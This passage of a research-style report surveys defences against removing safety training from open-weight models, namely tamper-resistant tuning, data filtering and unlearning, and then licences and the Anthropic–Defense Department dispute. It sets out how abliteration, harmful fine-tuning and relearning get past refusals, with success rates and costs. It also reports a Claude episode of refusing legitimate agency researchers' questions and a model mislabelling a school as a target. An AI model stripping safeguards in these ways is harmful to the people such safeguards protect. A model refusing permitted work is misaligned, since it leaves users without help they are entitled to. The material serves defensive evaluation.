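| Larger steps | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Larger steps | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise did far better than BECON on the first seed and worse on the other two. On average, BECON did better against one attack and about as well as RepNoise against the other. A developer who had tried only the first seed would have chosen RepNoise, the less reliable defence.

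### Attacks that need no training

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM are all designed to protect against fine-tuning, but an attacker who only needs to remove the model's refusals can try abliteration instead. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration on models protected by SEAM and TAR.

The main experiments used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and three public sets of harmful requests. Each pair of figures below gives the attack success rate before and after abliteration. The last column gives the unattacked model's score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%.

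| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% | 47.4% |

SEAM gave little protection because its penalty depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, which abliteration never calculates. TAR seems to have helped much more, but the model lost about 20 points on the knowledge test and refused 2.4% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary model. Some of its apparent safety may come from being a worse model, because a confused answer is less likely to count as harmful.

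TAR's figures are also less certain than they appear in the table. Another table in the same paper gives 77% instead of 33% for HarmBench, although the paper describes the search as the same. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 and BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% of the time against the ordinary model. Both rates were higher than in the first experiment, so the conditions must have differed. TAR reduced abliteration's success rate by 59 percentage points in the first experiment and 16 in the second.

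All of these rates favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they used one version, chosen in advance on separate requests, the BeaverTails rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. Ten versions chosen this way recovered on average 85% of the success of all 96. An attacker with the weights can easily make ten versions, so the lower single-version rates offer little reassurance.

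Kuo and colleagues also tested ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the attack these defences were supposed to stop. RepNoise and SEAM made almost no difference in this test. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of BeaverTails requests without an added defence, 75.8% with RepNoise, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR.

The researchers' own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's basic idea to abliteration. At each training step, the developer abliterates the model, calculates which changes would make the abliterated version worse at producing harmful text, and applies those changes to the original. On a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It lowered the rate from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, ART raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR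 lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

On the larger Llama model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining TAR and ART gave the best overall result, but abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself, which some developers attempt by filtering the pretraining data.

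### Longer simulated attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, published in June 2026, describes PATCHER, a defence that returns to TAR's approach and tries to make the simulated attacks much stronger. TAR's simulated attacks take a lot of computation because the developer has to run a new one for every adjustment to the model. PATCHER runs one long attack, saves the total change *δ* that the attack made to the weights, and reuses it for up to 1,000 adjustments before simulating another.

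During those adjustments, they minimise

*αL*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*),

where *L* is the model's error on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to answer safely even after the attack has moved its weights, and the second keeps it safe before any attack. The designers set *α* to 0.5, because training became unstable when they used only the first term.

They support the longer attacks with a mathematical limit on the error that comes from treating *δ* as fixed. For small steps of size *η*, the relative error is at most about

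*η*[*aT* + *b*(*T* − *t*)],

where *T* is the number of steps in the real attack and *t* the number in the simulated one. The constants *a* and *b* depend on how sharply the gradients change. Longer simulations reduce the second part, but the first part remains and grows with the length of the real attack.

The formula only partly explains why the method works. PATCHER gave little protection with 50-step simulations and much more with 300-step ones. But for a real attack of 2,000 steps, this increase lowers the formula's limit by at most 13%, whatever the constants are. The designers' experiments are therefore better evidence for using long simulations than the theory is.

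These experiments used three small models. In the main attack, the designers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of test requests, for PATCHER and for ordinary safety training on the same safe answers.

| Model | Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Main attack | 51.1% | 20.9% |
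| Qwen 3, 4 billion | Main attack | 54.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Main attack | 76.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Harmful data from a second source | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Harmful data from a third source | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Larger steps | 79.9% | 64.4% |

PATCHER helped in every row, but it helped least when the attack differed most from the simulations. In four further tests, the designers changed the attacker's training objective, and PATCHER did slightly or moderately worse than ordinary safety training in two. Its success rate also ranged from 4.0% to 44.9% depending on which standard algorithm the attacker used to update the weights. The designers suggest adding more kinds of attack to the simulations, which would probably help with those kinds.

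The size of the improvement also depends on which model judges the replies. With the main judge, a Qwen model, PATCHER's average on the smallest model was 30 percentage points lower than that of ordinary safety training. When four other language models judged the same experiment, the difference was only 3 to 6 points. A person's labels for 650 replies give the main judge some support. The judge classified 139 as harmful and the person 137, although they disagreed about 60 individual replies. PATCHER did better under every judge, so it probably helps, but a 30-point benefit is far from certain.

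In the PATCHER paper's tests on the two smaller models, TAR left the attacked model much less safe than ordinary safety training did, although PATCHER's designers had shortened TAR's training to match the other methods. On Llama 3, they used the weights that TAR's designers had published, and TAR's average was 73.9%, hardly better than ordinary safety training. These results fit poorly with Kuo and colleagues' finding that TAR gave a substantial benefit against fine-tuning.

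PATCHER made the 1.5-billion-weight model more resistant to jailbreaks, but its designers report no test against abliteration. All the published figures come from them, and the largest model they tested had 8 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many.

### Combining two defences

In September 2026, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* proposed VaccineBooster, a defence that combines two earlier methods, one protecting a model's activations and the other its weights. A developer might hope that the two together protect a model better than either alone. VaccineBooster's designers intended it for fine-tuning services, but a developer could also use it before publishing weights.

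The first method, Vaccine, pushes the model's activations in the direction that most weakens its safety and trains it to answer safely anyway. The second, Booster, simulates one step of harmful training. It then adds *λ*(*g*ₕ − *g*ₕ′) to the gradient of ordinary safety training, where *g*ₕ and *g*ₕ′ are the harmful gradients before and after the simulated step. This steers the model towards weights from which a harmful step makes little progress.

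The designers trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with Vaccine, with Booster and with the two combined, then fine-tuned all three versions on 500 harmful examples. Before the attack, every version refused all ten test requests. Afterwards the combined version refused two, Vaccine alone three and Booster alone five. But the combined version seemed to produce the least harmful text, scoring 0.315 on OpenAI's automatic measure of harmful content, where lower is safer, compared with 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster.

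Ten requests are too few to support that conclusion. When the designers trained and attacked the combined version again with the same settings, it refused four requests instead of two. They acknowledge that the difference between the methods is not statistically significant. They also didn't test a model with neither defence, so their results don't show whether any of the three versions was better than ordinary safety training.

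PATCHER makes that comparison for the two components, but on a different model, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen. After the main attack, the average success rate was 64.3% with Vaccine and 54.9% with Booster, compared with 51.1% for ordinary safety training. The combination might still do better than its parts, but showing that would take a much larger test, ideally an independent one.

### What a fair test must include

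A fair test has to include attacks that the defence was not trained against. These should use different harmful data, objectives and training methods, and should include abliteration as well as fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, argues that the attacker may not need to change the weights. Someone who runs the model can alter its prompts, or its activations as it runs, with far fewer resources. The tester should repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result along with the average.

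The tester also has to state what resources the attacker is assumed to have. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. Such a certificate is useful because the buyer knows what it doesn't cover. Tamirisa and colleagues set a similar limit. They gave 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable attack and assumed that nobody would spend a large fraction of the original training cost.

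Training steps are a convenient unit, but a poor measure of how much money and work an attack takes. One step can involve a few examples or many, and abliteration needs no training steps. Dollars and working hours would be easier to interpret. In 2024, removing the safeguards of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 cost less than 50 cents in computing. A defence that made this a thousand times as expensive would be a remarkable technical success, but the attack would still cost less than $500. OpenAI assumed a budget of more than a million dollars when it attacked its own open model.

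Skill is also becoming a weaker barrier. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker may soon have another AI model do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard. If so, a test that allows only a few hours of human work would underestimate what an ordinary attacker can do.

After the attack, the tester should measure whether the model gives correct and useful help, since a model that no longer refuses may also have become incoherent. More than one judge should grade the replies, and people should check a sample of the grades. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the leading developers of open models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards, though OpenAI published such a test the following month.

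Finally, a fair test has to measure how much the defence hinders lawful uses. The protected model should be about as capable as the original, and it should still learn from harmless data. The hardest cases are lawful uses close to the forbidden subject. A hospital might want to train a model on the treatment of poisoning, and a defence that blocks or penalises learning about toxic chemicals could make that impossible.

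After fine-tuning on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples, the PATCHER model answered 29.6% of the mathematics questions correctly when the researchers trained all its weights, but only 16.6% when they trained a small adapter. The defence does not appear to be the reason for the lower score, because an unprotected model with ordinary safety training scored 16.0% with the same kind of adapter.

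## Does it help to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model?

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can't provide it, even after someone removes its refusals. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out by filtering the pretraining data, discarding documents on dangerous subjects before training begins. They can also try unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove the knowledge. In biology, filtering withstands harmful fine-tuning much better than unlearning does, though neither is permanent. Both would probably do little to prevent help with targeting or drone guidance, because those tasks rely on skills that developers want their models to have.

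### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered that text. They wanted to leave out facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless on their own but related to biological weapons.

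The researchers first had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on these subjects. After checking, the list contained 6,178 terms, and any document with at least two of them was flagged. In a test, this method flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The strong filter discarded every suspect document, which removed about 8% of all documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents and kept those it rated harmless, so the weak filter discarded only 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering increased the amount of computation by less than 1%.

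The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Guessing among its four options scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a completion format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

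| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing in the completion format. On multiple choice they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, which could come from leftover knowledge or clues in the answer options. General ability hardly changed, and the weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test.

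### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores, presumably because the articles didn't contain the missing facts.

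The attack still took only 17 hours on two GPUs, about 0.2% of the GPU time originally needed to train the model. The researchers expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle, and point out that the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker doesn't need the questions, and the papers had already been published.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with a language model's help and put a summary of a relevant paper before each. The filtered models answered well, so they could use supplied knowledge they had never learned. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. Still, this weakness matters in practice, because web searches accounted for much of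 the improvement when OpenAI attacked its own open model.

The models in this experiment were small and had no training as chatbots. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how model size affects the result of filtering. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens, so an article could lose one medical passage and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

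This gap grew with model size, which is encouraging. But to catch up, these models needed medical text equal to less than 0.2% of their pretraining data, and that share fell as the models grew (Marosi and Antal, 2026, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*). Marosi and Antal argue that both trends have the same cause, because a model that improves at everything else falls further behind on the missing subject but can also learn it from fewer examples.

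Developers also filter the training data for models of DNA and proteins. One example is Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, which Wei, Siegel and Henderson discuss in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viral genomes its developers had excluded can improve some of its dangerous abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is hard to say how much protection it gave.

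### Unlearning after training

A developer who discovers a problem after pretraining would have to start again to filter the data, which is very expensive. Unlearning changes the finished weights instead. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to minimise

‖*h*(*d*) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*o*) − *h*₀(*o*)‖².

Here *h*(*d*) and *h*(*o*) are the activations that dangerous and ordinary text produce at one layer, and *h*₀(*o*) is what ordinary text produced in the original model. The vector *u* points in a random direction, *c* sets its length, and *α* balances the two terms. The first term makes the activations from dangerous text meaningless, much as RepNoise does, and the second keeps those from ordinary text as they were.

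If unlearning works, the model's WMDP score falls to about 25% while its scores on general tests stay the same. Researchers then check whether the change lasts by briefly fine-tuning the model on the removed material and retesting it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports such a test on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. A standard unlearning method, which makes dangerous text less probable, had lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score to 26%. Three passes through a small set of relearning examples raised the score to 51%, and a set of 60 examples raised it to 63%.

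Sixty examples are too few to teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides clearer evidence. Fine-tuning on texts about computer security also brought back knowledge of biology, and vice versa, while fine-tuning on unrelated text brought back neither. Security texts don't teach biology, so the training must have undone whatever was blocking the knowledge. Rathi and Radford saw the difference between blocked and missing knowledge in how fast models relearned. Their RMU model improved at medical text almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

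A good score straight after unlearning can therefore be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on three models that the methods with the best results before retraining allowed the most knowledge to return afterwards. In one exception, the unlearning method had damaged Zephyr so badly that the model scored 26% on general questions, and retraining raised that to 55%. Its score on the dangerous questions also rose by 17 points, but partly because retraining had restored some of its general ability.

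### Attempts to make the removal last

Several methods from 2026 slow relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* added its defence, BECON, to the unlearning of Zephyr, and 60 relearning examples then raised the WMDP-Bio score to 36%, compared with 63% without BECON. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compared versions of a model that had nearly the same score after unlearning, which makes the comparison fairer, and the attacker recovered less knowledge from the version that used its method. *Spectral Unlearning* reports a similar benefit from changing how the algorithm updates the weights.

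These results all come from the methods' designers. BECON was tested against an attack with 60 examples, far fewer than the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, so its result is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker willing to use much more data.

Other researchers prepare during pretraining to remove unwanted knowledge later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for the unwanted subject. When the model trained on text about that subject, only the reserved weights could change. When it trained on text known to be about something else, the researchers switched off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

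The reserved-weights method has an advantage over filtering when the labels are unreliable. If a dangerous document slips past a filter, the whole network learns from it, but with reserved weights, much of what the network learns from an unlabelled document still ends up in the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it, compared with 13 million after RMU. Filtering did about as well, at 85 to 92 million. The reserved-weights method kept more general knowledge than filtering for the same loss of biology, but it made general training about 6% less efficient.

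The advantage of filtering over later safeguards varies a lot between studies. Shilov and colleagues found an advantage of about sevenfold, and O'Brien and colleagues found one of more than tenfold. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed only 1.5 times as much text to relearn medicine after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as much after token filtering. The studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, so none of these figures is a general rule.

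A developer can also train against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and interrupted normal pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

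### Which developers filter their data

According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked. OpenAI gave slightly more detail about its GPT-OSS models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes it as saying it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could afford thorough filtering but were too secretive for outsiders to know whether they did it. These statements are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show what the companies do with their newest models.

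In one experiment published by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in the model's other abilities, but did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

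The study also found that the best classifier doesn't always make the best filter. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate at recognising harmful documents that another model had generated for the test. But when the researchers added it to their filter for real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data had a slightly higher weapons score. If harmful text is this hard to define for nuclear and biological weapons, it would probably be even harder to define for ordinary military subjects, which appear throughout history books and the news.

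### Rare knowledge and general skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because they were worse at recognising harm. Removing war stories and crime reports from pretraining might therefore do little to make a model refuse violent requests.

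Many violent tasks mostly require general skills. No published study appears to have filtered a model's training data for conventional weapons or targeting and then tested its skill at either. Shilov and colleagues came closest when they removed knowledge of the military and warfare from a model trained on Wikipedia, an experiment they report in an appendix. They measured how well the model predicted text on the subject, which is very different from finding a target or steering a drone. Any conclusion about those tasks therefore has to be inferred from other subjects.

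The most relevant evidence comes from chess and programming. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model on whole games but never corrected its predictions for positions where the king was in check. The model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, but it had learned most of what makes a good reply from other positions. Among legal replies, the move it rated most likely was the one actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance.

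When Marosi and Antal restored the missing corrections, their most advanced chess models learned to escape check with less than 1% of the data a new model would have needed. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled version of the rule, which was equally hard to learn from scratch but had nothing to do with chess. For a model with 7 billion weights, Marosi and Antal cut the amount of text about the programming language Rust to 3%, and the model also regained that skill with little data.

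Removing a model's knowledge of drone guidance software is probably more like removing its knowledge of Rust than its knowledge of virology. Guidance software combines programming, geometry and image processing, and a model without any of these would have little commercial value. Removing only the documents about guided weapons would leave most of the skill in place, since delivery drones need similar software. A model that can find a lost hiker in an aerial photograph can probably find a soldier too, and planning a route past air defences has a lot in common with planning one around bad weather.

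Filtering could still help with the rarer parts of weapons work, such as warhead design or what particular military vehicles look like. It would help most against people who can't get the missing material elsewhere, but an armed force can usually train the model on its own manuals, test results and combat footage.

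## What can contracts, licences and laws prevent?

Contracts, licences and laws can restrain an organisation that has customers, assets or a reputation to lose, but they do much less against a stranger with a copy of the weights. Even an organisation may refuse to accept limits. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to drive out a supplier that insisted on two limits, and a federal appeals court let the Department remove the supplier's models from military work.

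### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic sued over its treatment, so much of the dispute is on the public record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for the department, for example to allow offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

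Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It also could not see how the department used the model, so it might never have known if the department had broken the agreement. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

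Anthropic's chief executive refused, and gave a different kind of reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He says the department did not accept his offer to help make the models more reliable.

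Amodei objected to mass surveillance itself. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Better models would strengthen this objection, although they would remove his first one.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

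### Two rulings on the designation

The department had relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The judge found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. Once the department has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The day after the designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. The judge concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

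The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

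The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The evidence appears to concern a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable.

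Anthropic was defending two clauses in a contract, but the court treated restrictions trained into the model as the risk. On this reading, a developer could lose its Defense Department business because of its safety training, even if it acts in good faith.

Both rulings remain in force because they concern different laws. The California court's injunction blocks the broader measures, while the appeals court's decision lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. Other agencies may still use it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ.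 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing might come too late to make much commercial difference, since the department has already moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

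### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI says the agreement rules out domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the agreement's wording still allows any use the government considers legal.

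OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes language added on 2 March that bars domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements because its models run only in the cloud, behind its own safety systems and with security-cleared employees involved. If that is accurate, OpenAI has a chance of noticing a violation, which Anthropic lacked.

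Outsiders cannot check this because neither party has published the full contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept in March that he did not believe the contract contained the provision on intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral witness. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI was troubled by the agreement's reference to "intentional" surveillance, which could allow surveillance that the department calls accidental.

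A second dispute is directly about refusals. The Intercept sued for the department's contracts with AI companies and received a document that required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the department agreed to remove it. The department says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

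The department's handling of the request makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed version, withdrew that within hours, and said days later that it was not final. He promised to send the correct document but gave no date. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives it a reason for hostility, but it published both denials in full.

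By OpenAI's own account, the department asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is not known whether OpenAI supplied one. The February agreement for classified work has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the department blacked out all the text beneath it. Even if a contract omits the phrase, the company can still train the model to refuse less. The department had a practical reason to want fewer refusals, since the public version of GPT-5.2 answered very few of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner AI's test.

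### Who should set the limits

The department's best argument is about accountability. Soldiers can go to prison for breaking the law of war and their commanders answer to elected officials, while a company's executives answer to neither courts-martial nor voters. A soldier under fire cannot negotiate with a model that refuses to answer a question, and its developer cannot foresee every situation in which the answer would save lives. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, officials understandably found this unacceptable. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military and says it never sought a part in them.

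However, a limit to "lawful" use is weak where few laws apply. It also makes the department the first judge of its own conduct, often in secret.

Developers can reply that they know how their models fail. Vals AI's tests support Anthropic here, because one of Anthropic's models repeatedly marked a school as a military target. A supplier that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that use. But the department and its cloud suppliers also test each model before using it, so they need not rely on the developer's judgement of its reliability. The moral argument is harder to settle by testing. It also depends on which company holds the contract, and the department can switch to a supplier with fewer moral objections. Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses it objected to but did not stop the department from seeking those uses elsewhere.

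Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticises both sides. She told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. She also objects to private companies deciding how far to constrain a state's military, because states have their own obligations in war and should not hand them to a supplier.

Critics who share this view want public rules that would bind every supplier and still apply when contracts change. The case for such rules is strongest on surveillance, where Amodei himself blames a gap in the law. But the government would have to pass a law restricting itself, and until it does, a private contract may be the only limit, even if it is a poor one.

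### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has a public rule on autonomous weapons, but it is a Defense Department policy, not a statute. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack.

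Developers of these systems must test them under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to interfere. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as those that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

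A language model that only marks targets in drone footage would usually not need this review, because a person still decides whether to fire. That person may have only seconds to decide and little reason to doubt the model, in which case the legal distinction matters less than it appears to. The directive also doesn't cover refusals. The department could remove them by fine-tuning without violating the directive, provided that any resulting autonomous weapon passed its tests and reviews. Because the directive is policy rather than law, the department can also rewrite it without asking Congress.

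### Licences for released weights

A developer that publishes weights does not negotiate a contract with each user, but it can attach a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 forbids military and warfare applications and the development of illegal weapons. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta's licence did not stop the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT without such permission.

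Other developers have chosen licences that forbid neither military use nor the removal of safeguards. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both long used for ordinary software. EdgeRunner AI therefore needed no special permission from OpenAI to train gpt-oss-20b on military documents or to abliterate the resulting model.

Even a strict licence is hard to enforce. The developer has to learn of the violation, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. It may also have trouble claiming copyright in the model's weights. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets the weights, so lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers them. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but someone who got the weights from a third party may never have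 agreed to the contract.

Licences probably have the most effect on companies that would have behaved fairly well anyway. A drone manufacturer with investors and a legal department may avoid a model whose licence forbids weapons work, if only because a rival or a journalist might find out. Meta's terms are unlikely to deter someone planning a bombing, who already risks much more serious legal consequences than those for breaching a licence.

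### Hosts and sellers

Websites that distribute models can remove them, which is quicker than suing. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum known for racist abuse. But the site lists thousands of abliterated models, so it does not seem to remove models just because they no longer refuse requests. A stricter policy would also affect security researchers and others who use such models lawfully, and the site would have to test models to find those whose names and descriptions don't mention that refusals have been removed.

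Removing models from one site also tends to move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users had saved copies, and 404 Media reported two months later that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Such a ban still makes a model harder to find for people who are only curious, but it doesn't stop a determined user who can find one surviving copy.

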